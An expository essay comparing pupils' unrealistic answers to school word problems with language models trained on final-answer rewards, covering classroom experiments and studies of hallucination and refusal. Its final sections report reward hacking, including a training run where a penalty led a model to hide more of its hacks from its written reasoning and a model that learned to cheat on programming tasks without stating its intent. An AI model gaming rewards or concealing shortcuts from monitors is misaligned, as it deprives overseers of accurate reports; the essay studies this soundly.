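Researchers have tried several ways to get pupils to think about a word problem before they calculate. Some added a warning or a picture to the test. Others replaced the written problem with a practical task, or gave a class several weeks of redesigned lessons.

### Warnings and pictures

If pupils calculate because they trust every problem a teacher sets, a warning should make them more careful. In 1997, Yoshida and colleagues gave Japanese pupils a general warning before a test containing realistic problems. These pupils gave realistic reactions 20% of the time, compared with 15% for pupils who had no warning, a difference that could be due to chance. In the earlier replications, the Chinese group that reached 21% had read only that some problems weren't as easy as they seemed. The Chinese group that reached 28% had read instructions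 to ask themselves what real situation lay behind each problem and whether plain arithmetic suited it. According to De Corte and colleagues, stronger warnings, like Reusser and Stebler's that some problems might have no solution, had weak effects at best.

A pupil who believes the warning may still look for a difficulty and not find one. Dewolf and colleagues therefore added pictures in two parallel studies published in 2014, one in Turkey and one in Belgium. Children aged 10 and 11 solved eight standard and eight realistic problems. Some saw a picture of the situation beside each problem, some were warned that the test contained unusual problems, some got both and some got neither. The researchers expected the pictures to help children imagine the scene, especially if they had also been warned. But the share of realistic reactions was between 9.7% and 13.8% in the four Turkish groups and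 between 10.5% and 13.6% in the Belgian ones.

The researchers then tracked the eyes of students in higher education and found that they hardly looked at the pictures. In a follow-up experiment, students saw each picture on its own for five seconds before the problem, and some were also told that the pictures would be useful. Neither change led to more realistic answers.

The pictures may not have shown the difficulty clearly enough, so the researchers redrew them for a third attempt, with 288 fifth- and sixth-graders. The new drawing for the planks problem had one box for the planks Steve could use and another for waste. A third of the pupils got this version, a third got it with the waste box highlighted in orange, and the rest got a plain drawing. The rate of realistic reactions was 20% with the unhighlighted waste box, 26% with the highlighted one and 25% with the plain drawing.

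All these pupils had heard that some problems were unclear and that they should write down why. They also knew that nobody would grade the test, so a wish to protect their marks can't explain why most of them raised no objections. As with the ungraded test in Berlin, though, they may have carried over a habit from graded work.

Afterwards, the researchers showed the pupils each problem again with ready-made answers, such as "8 pieces" and "more than 8 pieces" for the rope, and asked which was best. Pupils chose the realistic answer only 39% of the time. When they had first given the plain calculation, they switched just under a quarter of the time.

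Forgetting about the knots does not easily explain this on its own, since "more than 8" is a strong hint. Some pupils may have seen the point but still chosen 8 because they took "best" to mean the answer a teacher would want. The trainee teachers in Flanders who marked plain calculations more generously than realistic answers would have agreed with them. Other pupils may not have understood why anyone would need more than 8, as the answers came without explanations. Dewolf and colleagues compared their pupils to the people in Luchins's water-jar experiments, who had practised one method so often that they missed a simpler one.

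### Tiles for a doll's house

The American sixth-graders who booked minivans by telephone did much better than they had on a similar problem in an interview. But they made the call last, so the study can't show whether it would have changed how they handled the next written problem.

In *Students’ Overreliance on Linearity*, Van Dooren, De Bock and colleagues (2005) used written problems to study a proportional shortcut, in which pupils assume that doubling one quantity always doubles another. In one problem, John needs 15 minutes to paint a square ceiling with 3-metre sides, and pupils must estimate how long he needs for one with 6-metre sides. Doubling the time gives 30 minutes. But the second ceiling is twice as long and twice as wide, so it has four times the area and takes about an hour.

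Of 93 sixth-graders, 72 gave the proportional answer. The researchers divided these 72 into three groups of equal size, matched for their performance in mathematics, and interviewed each pupil alone two days later about a doll's house. It takes 4 square tiles to cover a square floor with 12-centimetre sides. How many of them would cover a square floor with 36-centimetre sides? The sides are three times as long, so proportional reasoning gives 12 tiles, and the right answer is

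4 × 3² = 36

One group read this as an ordinary word problem. A second group also had a drawing of the two squares. The third group measured the actual floors, laid four tiles on the small one, and then had to fetch exactly enough tiles for the large one. One or two days after the interview, all three groups took another written test, which included a problem about spreading manure on a square field.

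| Form of the doll's house problem | Right in the interview | Proportional answer in the interview | Right on the field problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Text and drawing | 16 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Real floors and tiles | 20 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 3 of 24 |

The real floors nearly eliminated an error that all these pupils had made two days earlier. The drawing also helped a great deal, unlike the pictures in the studies by Dewolf and colleagues. Van Dooren and colleagues suggest that pupils felt more obliged to use a drawing when an interviewer sat with them. With groups this small, the difference between 16 and 20 right answers could easily be due to chance. But pupils also found the answer faster with the tiles, averaging 76 seconds compared with 139.

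They were also more certain of their answers. Marlies fitted the small floor onto the large one nine times, fetched 36 tiles and said she was certain. Deborah, who had the drawing, sketched nine small floors inside the large one and also got 36, but would only call her answer "probably correct". "It could be a tricky question," she said. Her own sketch had shown her that the answer was right, but she still wondered whether the person who set the problem intended a trick.

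The researchers scored all three groups by the number of tiles, so only final answers counted. These pupils still dropped a shortcut once they could see and handle what the problem described. Answer-only scoring evidently doesn't prevent pupils from picturing a situation.

But the improvement disappeared almost at once. Pupils were told that Carl needs 8 hours to manure a field with 200-metre sides and asked how long he needs for one with 400-metre sides. Of the 36 pupils who had solved the doll's house problem with a drawing or tiles, only two gave the right answer of 32 hours, and 33 went back to proportional reasoning. Four pupils with tiles had got the interview question wrong but could then cover the large floor and see how many tiles it took. Only one of them solved the field problem.

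This fits the idea that people keep separate estimates for kinds of problem they can tell apart. The field problem looked just like the ceiling problem and nothing like a box of tiles, so pupils treated it the same way as the ceiling problem. The interview also tested pupils rather than teaching them, and they may have needed someone to point out that field and floor problems use the same mathematics.

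### A course on realistic problems

In *Teaching Realistic Mathematics Modeling in the Elementary School* (1997), Verschaffel and De Corte reported an attempt to change what a whole class expected of word problems. According to Kelemen's *Fejlesztõ kísérletek a realisztikus matematikai problémák megoldásában*, a Hungarian review of teaching experiments, one class of 19 fifth-graders took the course, while two others, of 18 and 17, followed the normal curriculum. The course had five units of two and a half hours each, spread over two to three weeks, and researchers taught it instead of the class's own teacher.

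Each unit covered one way a plain calculation can go wrong. The first dealt with remainders, as in the army's bus problem, and the second with groups that overlap, such as the guests at a joint birthday party. The third dealt with answers that may be off by one. For example, someone born in 1993 might be 12 or 13 during 2006, depending on their birthday. In the fourth, pupils had to supply facts missing from the text, such as how much rope the knots use. In the fifth, they had to decide when proportion doesn't apply, as with a runner who gets tired.

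Pupils worked on problems in small groups and then discussed them as a class. The researchers openly negotiated new rules with them about what counted as a good problem, a good method and a good answer. A pupil could now give a range, or say that the answer depended on something, and the class would take it seriously.

The pupils who took the course gave significantly more realistic answers at the end than at the start. Neither of the other classes changed significantly, although one of them was told in a 15-minute introduction just before the final test that routine calculation would lead to wrong answers on some problems. The course pupils improved more on the five kinds of problem they had studied than on five related kinds. A month later, about 40% of their answers were realistic on both sets, more than twice the 17% in the original Flemish test, though the pupils and some of the problems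 were different. De Corte and colleagues mention that Renkl repeated the course in Germany with similarly promising results.

A single class of 19 is a small basis for any conclusion. The researchers had designed the course and presumably taught it with enthusiasm, and a different class might have responded less well. The pupils may also have learned a new routine, writing "it depends" under any problem that looks suspicious because they noticed that this answer is well received. A count of realistic reactions would include such answers as successes.

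Even if the whole gain was genuine, the study can't show what produced it, because the course changed at least four things together:

- The problems changed, so that plain calculation stopped working. In the earlier worked example with invented numbers, this was enough to make the shortcut a bad choice under unchanged marking.
- Pupils discussed their answers, which may help even without credit, as explaining did for Siegler's five-year-olds.
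- The class had different teachers, who knew what the researchers hoped to see.
- The new rules gave approval to answers that an ordinary key would reject.

Only the last of these changes how credit is given. To measure its effect, the researchers would have needed another class with the same problems, discussions and teachers but the usual marking.

In *Learning to Solve Mathematical Application Problems*, Verschaffel, De Corte and colleagues (1999) tested a longer version of the course in four classes and compared them with seven others. This time the classes' own teachers taught it, after careful preparation. According to Kelemen, it had 20 lessons of an hour to an hour and a half over about three months. The new rules were also more explicit. The class, rather than the teacher, would decide which solution was right after hearing the arguments for and against each one. Pupils also learned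 that a rough estimate is sometimes a better answer than an exact number.

The pupils on the course gave more realistic answers than the comparison classes, both at the end and three months later, but still less than half the time. They also did better on an ordinary mathematics test, so thinking about reality doesn't seem to have hurt their standard work. In a questionnaire, their attitudes to mathematics and beliefs about word problems improved only slightly. If the new rules had been the main cause of the gains, those beliefs might have changed more. Fifteen of the 20 lessons taught a five-step method for solving problems, which may have contributed more than the rules did.

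After a course like this, pupils return to ordinary textbooks, where the old shortcut works again. *Students' Non-realistic Mathematical Modeling as a Drawback of Teachers' Beliefs* (Depaepe, De Corte and Verschaffel, 2015) describes an analysis of the Greek fifth-grade textbook before and after a national reform in 2003. The new problems were closer to pupils' lives and interests, but hardly any required knowledge of the world to solve, and the few exceptions were division problems with remainders. A more familiar story may be more pleasant to read, but pupils can still skip it if the numbers are enough to find the answer. In two series of Spanish textbooks, researchers judged 95% of the word problems to be stereotyped and easy.

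### Teaching the structure of a problem

Schema instruction tackles the keyword strategy by teaching pupils to look for the structure of the story instead of a word that suggests an operation. *Implementing Schema Instruction to Support Young Children With Word Problems* (Hardy, Powell and Saglam-Ak, 2026) reviews its use in the first years of school, where most word problems have one of three structures. In a Total problem, parts make up a whole, as a family's dogs and cats make up its pets. In a Difference problem, the pupil compares a larger amount with a smaller one. In a Change problem, an amount goes up or down.

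One Change problem in the review begins with some pencils in a cup. The teacher puts in 10 more, and now there are 13. How many were there to start with? A pupil who relies on keywords sees "more" and answers 23. A pupil who has learned the structures asks what is happening in the story, recognises that an amount has gone up, and writes down a relation that holds for every story of this kind:

start + change = end

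The story gives the change and the end, so the pupil writes ? + 10 = 13 and finds that the cup started with 3 pencils. The pupil decides to subtract only after identifying the missing quantity. If the story had given the start and the change, the pupil would have used the same relation but added. This is one reason not to teach "subtraction problems" as a type. Powell and Fuchs found no more evidence for defining problems by a single operation than for teaching keywords.

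Some programmes also have pupils practise on stories that have no numbers or no unknown to find. Pupils only have to name the story's structure. They cannot use direct translation, because there are no numbers to translate or no question to answer.

Hardy and colleagues found 13 experiments with about 2,100 first- and second-graders. Fuchs and colleagues ran the four largest, which were all randomised trials. This table gives their results as effect sizes, meaning the gap in standard deviations between pupils who had schema instruction and those who had ordinary lessons. The last two trials each tested two versions of the teaching.

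| Year and pupils | Test close to the teaching | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, 270 second-graders | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 2014, 1,102 second-graders | 0.86 | 0.15 and 0.05 |
| 2021, 391 first-graders at risk of difficulties | 1.08 and 1.75 | – |
| 2022, 240 second-graders with difficulties | 1.36 and 1.51 | – |

The gains on the close tests are large for education research. With an effect of 0.86, the average pupil who had the instruction would score above about 80% of those who hadn't. With an effect of 0.05, the figure is 52%, barely different from no effect, and none of the results on the broader tests was statistically significant. Smaller gains are to be expected on those tests, since they included multiplication, division and kinds of problem the pupils hadn't studied. But if pupils had picked up a general habit of picturing the story, it should have helped them there too.

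Researchers nearly always judged success by counting right answers, as an answer-only grader would. Two small studies also recorded how the children worked. Luevano and Collins gave four second-graders one point for drawing the correct diagram and another for the correct answer. All four improved at the diagrams, but only two clearly improved at the answers. In a study by Hughes and Cuevas, three of four second-graders used the method more often, but only two scored higher at the end than at the start, and one scored lower. Eight children are too few to support firm conclusions, but a grader who looked only at answers would have missed progress in several of them.

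Right answers on these tests can also hide a new shortcut. If every problem has one of three structures, a pupil can learn to recognise each by its usual phrasing, much as others learn keywords. Such a pupil might well classify the captain's 26 sheep and 10 goats as a Total problem and answer 36. The review covers only routine problems, each with a single correct solution, so its results don't show whether pupils who learn the structures would notice that a question has no answer.

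### Changing only the marking

None of these attempts isolates the effect of grading. To do that, researchers would have to give two sets of classes the same lessons and problems but grade them differently. In one set, pupils would earn credit for the right number. In the other, they would earn full credit for a number only if they explained how it fitted the story, and they could also earn credit for showing that a question had no answer. After a few months, everyone would take the same ungraded test, with inconsistent, realistic and unanswerable problems mixed with standard ones. No published study of school word problems appears to have done this.

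It wouldn't need to be enormous. Suppose that the share of realistic answers typically varies between classes with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points (an invented figure), and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points. The usual formula gives the number of classes needed on each side as

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (8 / 10)² ≈ 10

Dewolf and colleagues recruited 16 classes for their study of highlighted drawings, and the longer Flemish course involved 11. Getting teachers to keep to a marking scheme for months without changing how they taught would be harder than recruiting classes, because a teacher who has to mark explanations will probably start discussing them.

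Comparing countries is a rough substitute. Depaepe and colleagues report that Chinese teachers and trainees judged realistic answers more favourably than trainees in Flanders and Italy did. If marking were the main influence, Chinese pupils should answer much more realistically than others. Yet Chinese pupils who read a simple warning gave realistic reactions 21% of the time, compared with 20% for Japanese pupils who were given one. This is only weak evidence against an effect of marking, because nobody has measured how Japanese teachers mark such answers and the two countries' schools differ in other ways.

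Chinese pupils may also seldom benefit from their teachers' more favourable view. When Duan and colleagues asked 20 Chinese primary teachers about realistic problems, most criticised them as ambiguous and likely to confuse pupils. The teachers typically suggested rewriting them as standard problems, for instance by stating that the runner keeps a constant speed. With that sentence added, 170 seconds becomes the right answer, and pupils gain nothing by considering that the runner would tire.

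## Language models rewarded for final answers

Developers of language models can run the kind of comparison that schools haven't, by training two copies of one model in different ways.

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities. It first learns them from an enormous amount of existing text, which includes a great many word problems with solutions. Reinforcement fine-tuning is a later stage that makes rewarded outputs more likely. With a reward for final answers, it repeats four steps:

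1. The model receives a problem and writes out a solution, with its final answer in a marked box.
2. A program compares the answer in the box with the known answer and ignores everything else.
3. The solution earns 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that the tokens of a solution that did better than expected become slightly more likely, and those of a solution that did worse become less likely.

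To know what to expect, the training program keeps an estimate, V, of the reward the model will earn from each point in a solution. In a common set-up, the adjustment for each token depends on

r − V

where r is the final reward. The same difference drives the update rule for pupils. Since r depends only on the box, a mistaken step gets credit along with the good ones whenever the number at the end is right. Over many attempts, mistakes that usually spoil the answer become rarer, but harmless-looking ones can survive.

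### Training on problems that all have answers

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models in this way. Three had seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the fourth had 1.5 billion. The researchers used 40,007 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, and 200 rounds of 1,024 attempts, or about five attempts at each problem. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, so the models had explicit permission not to give a number, unlike most of the pupils given the captain's-age problem.

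Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also refused less often. Song and colleagues call this drop in refusals the "hallucination tax". A hallucination is a confident answer with no basis.

Every training problem had an answer, so refusing never earned a reward, while even a wild guess had some chance of being right. Similarly, a pupil whose worksheets never include an unanswerable problem can only lose marks by checking for one.

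But the Alibaba model already gave answers to 70% of the unanswerable problems before Song and colleagues rewarded anything, so its earlier training must account for those. The experiment shows that a final-answer reward can make an existing habit nearly universal, but not that the reward created the habit.

### Adding questions without answers

In another set of training runs, Song and colleagues replaced a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones. To make these, they gave OpenAI's o3-mini some examples and had it rewrite ordinary problems. In the original version of one example, Suzanne's parents pledge $10 for the first kilometre of a 5-kilometre charity race and double the amount for each further kilometre, for a total of $310. The rewritten version leaves out the length of the race. In another example, which is closer to the captain's age problem, Brittany, Alex and Jamy share 600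 marbles, and the question is how many Johnson has.

The reward was

- 1 for the right answer to an answerable problem
- 1 for "I don't know" in reply to an unanswerable problem
- 0 for anything else.

This table gives refusal rates on three sets of unanswerable questions. In each cell, the left figure is for a model trained only on the original problems, and the right figure is for a copy trained on the mixture.

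| Model | School word problems | Rewritten competition problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% / 81% | 1% / 73% | 1% / 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% / 85% | 2% / 90% | 9% / 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% / 79% | 0% / 75% | 1% / 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% / 4% | 0% / 1% | 16% / 35% |

The three bigger models changed more than pupils did in any teaching experiment. The two runs differed only in their problems. Both used the same reward rule, and the program still checked only the answer in the box. Answer-only grading removed most refusals with the first set of problems but produced many with the second, because "I don't know" was sometimes the correct answer there.

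In one problem from the study, someone writes the whole numbers from 1 upwards on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers that average 35 7/17. The list must have run to 69, and the erased number was 7. The rewritten version doesn't say that the list starts at 1. A model trained without unanswerable problems gave no reason for assuming there were 18 numbers, but from that it correctly worked out that they ran from 27 to 44 and that 37 was missing. Both 7 and 37 fit the rewritten problem, so it has no single answer. The copy trained on a mixture that included unanswerable problems pointed this out and wrote "I don't know."

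Adding sheep to goats is a different sort of mistake from the blackboard answer, because no plausible assumption connects the animals to the captain's age. The blackboard answer is more like the answer of 11 guests to the joint birthday party, which could be right. Song and colleagues' test includes questions that invite both sorts of mistake, so a model with a high refusal rate may still handle one sort better than the other.

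It is unclear why the smallest model hardly learned to refuse when a tenth of the problems were unanswerable. When Song and colleagues raised the share to 30%, its average refusal rate on the unanswerable sets reached about 90%. It still got about 49% of the solvable problems right, so it wasn't refusing everything and was able to recognise unanswerable problems.

A likely explanation is that a model has to try refusing before training can reward it, and early attempts may be badly aimed. Suppose the model at first refuses at random, and would otherwise solve a share p of the answerable problems. With a share u of the problems unanswerable, each random refusal changes its expected reward by

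u − (1 − u) × p

With p at 0.49, this is −0.34 when u is 10% and −0.04 when u is 30%. In the first case, training would tend to eliminate refusals before the model had learned which questions to refuse. In the second, refusals would carry almost no penalty, so the model would have time to learn. The larger models may have been better at choosing which questions to refuse from the start. At a share of 1%, none of the four models learned to refuse much.

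Learning to refuse slightly lowered scores on solvable problems. Across five tests, the four models scored an average of 2 to 4 percentage points lower with the mixture. Qwen2.5-7B went from 90% to 88% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and stayed at 70% on a harder set. The largest drops, of up to 10 points, came on a competition with only 40 problems. The smallest model lost 10 points there even though it had learned almost no refusals, so chance may explain some of the loss. Scores fell further as the share of unanswerable problems in the mixture grew. When half were unanswerable, the Llama model's average on solvable problems fell from 36% to 25%.

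Errors in the answer key may have added to the harm. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewritten problems and judged 87% to be properly unanswerable. On roughly one in eight, then, training rewarded a model for giving up when it shouldn't have, a fault rather like the one in Benny's answer key. The two researchers also disagreed fairly often before they discussed their judgements, which suggests that even experts can't always tell at once whether a competition problem has an answer. For the final test, the researchers used only problems that people had verified.

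Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge, because training on mathematics also taught them to refuse unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are. If so, the models transferred what they learned far better than the pupils with the doll's house did. But the test included no answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to refuse everything except ordinary mathematics would have scored 100%.

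*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives some reason to think that models can learn to do more than refuse every question. Its training brought Qwen3-4B, a newer model, to at least 79% on the unanswerable parts of two of the same tests. In another model, made-up answers fell quickly at the start of training and accuracy then rose steadily, which couldn't have happened if the model had refused everything.

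*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) reports a related effect outside mathematics. Training models to reason with reinforcement learning made them more likely to invent or misuse tools, such as a search function. Every remedy tested in the paper made the models less useful, so the small loss of accuracy that Song and colleagues reported may not be typical.

### Exams that reward guessing

Song and colleagues' reward gives nothing for "I don't know" on a solvable problem, however hard. A model that recognises a problem as solvable but can't solve it still does best to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech compare this to a student taking an exam where a blank and a wrong answer both score zero, so the student should never leave a blank. Most of the popular tests for comparing models are marked the same way, so a model that guesses when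 unsure ranks above an equally knowledgeable one that admits it doesn't know.

Their remedy is to tell the model, in each question, how confident it has to be. With a threshold t, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with a chance p of being right expects to earn

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 marks, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 75% sure.

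OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time and wrong only 26%, because it declined to answer about half the questions. Counting only correct answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead. With one mark deducted for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

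Kalai and colleagues argue that tests are only part of the cause. Models would make some things up after learning from text alone, they say, particularly about facts that appear only once in that text, such as an obscure person's birthday. The tests then give developers little reason to train this out. The Alibaba model fits that account, since it answered most unanswerable problems even before Song and colleagues trained it with rewards.

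A penalty for wrong answers works only on a model or pupil that has some doubt about the answer. It would have given the Berlin pupil who put a question mark beside a sum a reason to withdraw the number, but it would not have helped the classmate who thought 173 songs was right.

### Giving models the pupils' problems

Strohmaier and colleagues tested whether models make the same mistakes as pupils. They gave 287 word problems to five OpenAI models, sending each problem to each model five times, and one of the researchers read and classified all 7,175 answers. The problems included 39 from the research on pupils, including the captain, planks and rope problems. The table shows how often the answers were acceptable on these classical problems and on a sample from GSM8K.

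| Model | GSM8K | Classical problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8% | 71.8% |
| o3 | 98.6% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.0% | 80.0% |

The models' failures seem similar to students'. Only one of the 25 answers to the rope problem, from GPT-5, was acceptable. GPT-4.1 calculated that a girl had −3 peaches, noted that this was unusual, and continued with the solution. When problems made no sense, o3 worked out an answer without saying so 29% of the time.

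Strohmaier and colleagues conclude from results like these that models don't make sense of word problems. In their view, a model translates the text directly into a solution, token by token, without building a situation model, and does this so well that it fails only where the situation matters. They also blame the problems that developers use. Of 213 studies they reviewed, 146 tested models on GSM8K, which consists almost entirely of standard problems that a program can score. Older collections were even more predictable. In 2021, Patel and colleagues found that the AI systems of the time could correctly answer 60% to 80% of the problems in two collections even after the question was deleted.

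The scoring was stricter for models than for pupils. Flemish pupils got credit for a plain calculation if they also noted a difficulty, but models did not. The models' 80% therefore isn't directly comparable to the Flemish pupils' 17%, and the models' lead would probably be larger under the pupils' rules.

The models also worked under something like a didactic contract. Each problem came with the statement "You're solving a mathematical word problem", and the researchers set GPT-5 to give brief answers. A model could have considered the knots in the rope but left them out of its answer because of the statement or the brevity setting.

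Memorisation, on the other hand, may have raised the scores. The captain's age problem is famous, and many web pages explain the trick. The models declined to answer mostly when the question plainly had nothing to do with the story, as in this type of problem, and less often when the nonsense was subtler. That pattern is consistent with memorisation, though obvious nonsense is also easier to spot. Strohmaier and colleagues rewrote 20 problems from PISA, the international school test, keeping the mathematics but changing the story. The o3 model solved all the original and rewritten problems, so memorisation can't explain its success on standard problems. The researchers did not rewrite the classical problems, so the models may be worse at spotting absurd questions than the table suggests.

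The claim about how models work is harder to defend than the claim about their mistakes. All five models write token by token, but the share of realistic problems they handled properly rose from 47% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 85% for o3. In Song and colleagues' experiment, two copies of Qwen2.5-7B with the same design refused 1% and 73% of the same questions. Producing text one token at a time evidently doesn't stop a model from checking whether a question has an answer. Whether it checks depends heavily on whether its training encouraged it to. Strohmaier and colleagues nearly accept this when they say that different training or prompts would very likely improve the results.

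Models have also done things that are hard to describe as the review's "superficial solution process". In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing out full proofs, and in 2026 other models proved theorems that nobody had proved before. Matching cue words won't produce such proofs, and there were no published ones to memorise. But proving a theorem doesn't require the kind of knowledge that the rope problem does, because a theorem states its assumptions, whereas the solver of the rope problem has to think of the knots, which aren't mentioned. A model could be very good at proving theorems and still be careless about problems like the rope one.

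The 80% figure is old by the field's standards, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Evidence on later models comes from other kinds of question. *why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, also compared many models and found that the ones that cheated more on practical computing tasks more often made up answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a software tool that doesn't exist. The paper treats this as weak evidence of a general tendency to bluff, and says that developers' priorities could explain both behaviors.

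### Rewarding the reasoning

Rewarding the reasoning steps is an alternative to rewarding only final answers, which can let bad reasoning through. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two in 2022, in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, using GSM8K. Training on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as training on steps, and it needed much less marking by people. Among solutions with a right answer, the share containing faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% in the best earlier system to 3.4% in theirs. To get sound steps, they needed either feedback on the steps or a second model that had learned to imitate such feedback.

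The second model could learn much of this from final answers because faulty steps more often lead to wrong numbers. A model trained to predict whether a solution will turn out right therefore also learns to give bad steps low scores. This works only on problems where a wrong method seldom reaches the right number. It wouldn't work on a worksheet of consistent word problems, where the keyword strategy always gives the right answer.

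Not all developers switched to grading steps. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had rewarded its R1 model largely for final answers. It had tried scoring steps but gave up, partly because it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and partly because a model in training learns to exploit an automatic grader. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (2025) reports more success with a proposed reward that takes account of factual accuracy. It found that training for reasoning increased hallucinations, and reports that the new reward reduced them while improving reasoning.

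*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also affected what the model wrote while it reasoned. The shortcuts were reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that its designers didn't intend. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

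During the run, wording related to hacking became 61% less frequent. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the drop in wording must therefore have come from less wording about each mentioned hack, or from solutions without a hack.

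In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the written reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, had reported the same effect in a deliberate test. When researchers heavily penalised a model for writing that it meant to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to cheat without stating its intention.

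Uesato and colleagues rewarded steps for being correct, while the penalty in Google's run lowered the model's reward for describing a shortcut. A pupil who loses marks for writing "I just added the numbers" can most easily avoid the penalty by leaving the sentence out. Even a reward for correct steps can fail if a model can produce steps that only look correct, much as the New York geometry pupils could memorise their proofs. It is much harder to get such steps past proof-checking software such as Lean, because it tests whether each step follows from the ones before.

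### How far the comparison with pupils goes

A language model has no teacher or classmates, so obedience and embarrassment can't explain why it gives the captain an age. A learner can therefore acquire the habit without either motive, though this doesn't show that pupils do. Models also aren't fully isolated from social influences. They may have picked up the didactic contract by imitation, because they learn from text that people wrote, including many school exercises that end with a number, and developers often train them further on people's ratings of their answers.

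Effort also plays a different role for models. In the worked example, pupils took the shortcut because it saved effort. Song and colleagues' reward did not penalize long solutions, so their models had no similar reason to finish quickly. They stopped refusing simply because refusals earned no reward.

Models also need far more practice than pupils. The two instruction-trained models in the experiment were the fastest to learn to refuse unanswerable problems, often within 50 rounds. With a tenth of the problems unanswerable, 50 rounds still include about 5,000 attempts at them, each scored immediately. In Antonin's class, all but one of the seven-year-olds picked out every impossible problem on a sheet a week after discussing a single example. Pupils can understand an explanation of why a question has no answer and apply it the same day, so a change in marking that a teacher explains might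 work much faster on them than on a model. It might also work less reliably, since a pupil can forget or disbelieve the explanation.

The main advantage of experiments on models is that researchers know exactly what earned credit, which they usually can't know about a pupil's previous five years. But knowing the reward doesn't tell them in advance which habits it will strengthen. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more common during training, because researchers still mostly debate them in qualitative terms. Google's engineers also knew the rule for their penalty, but they had to analyse the finished run to find out how much shortcut-taking the model had stopped mentioning.
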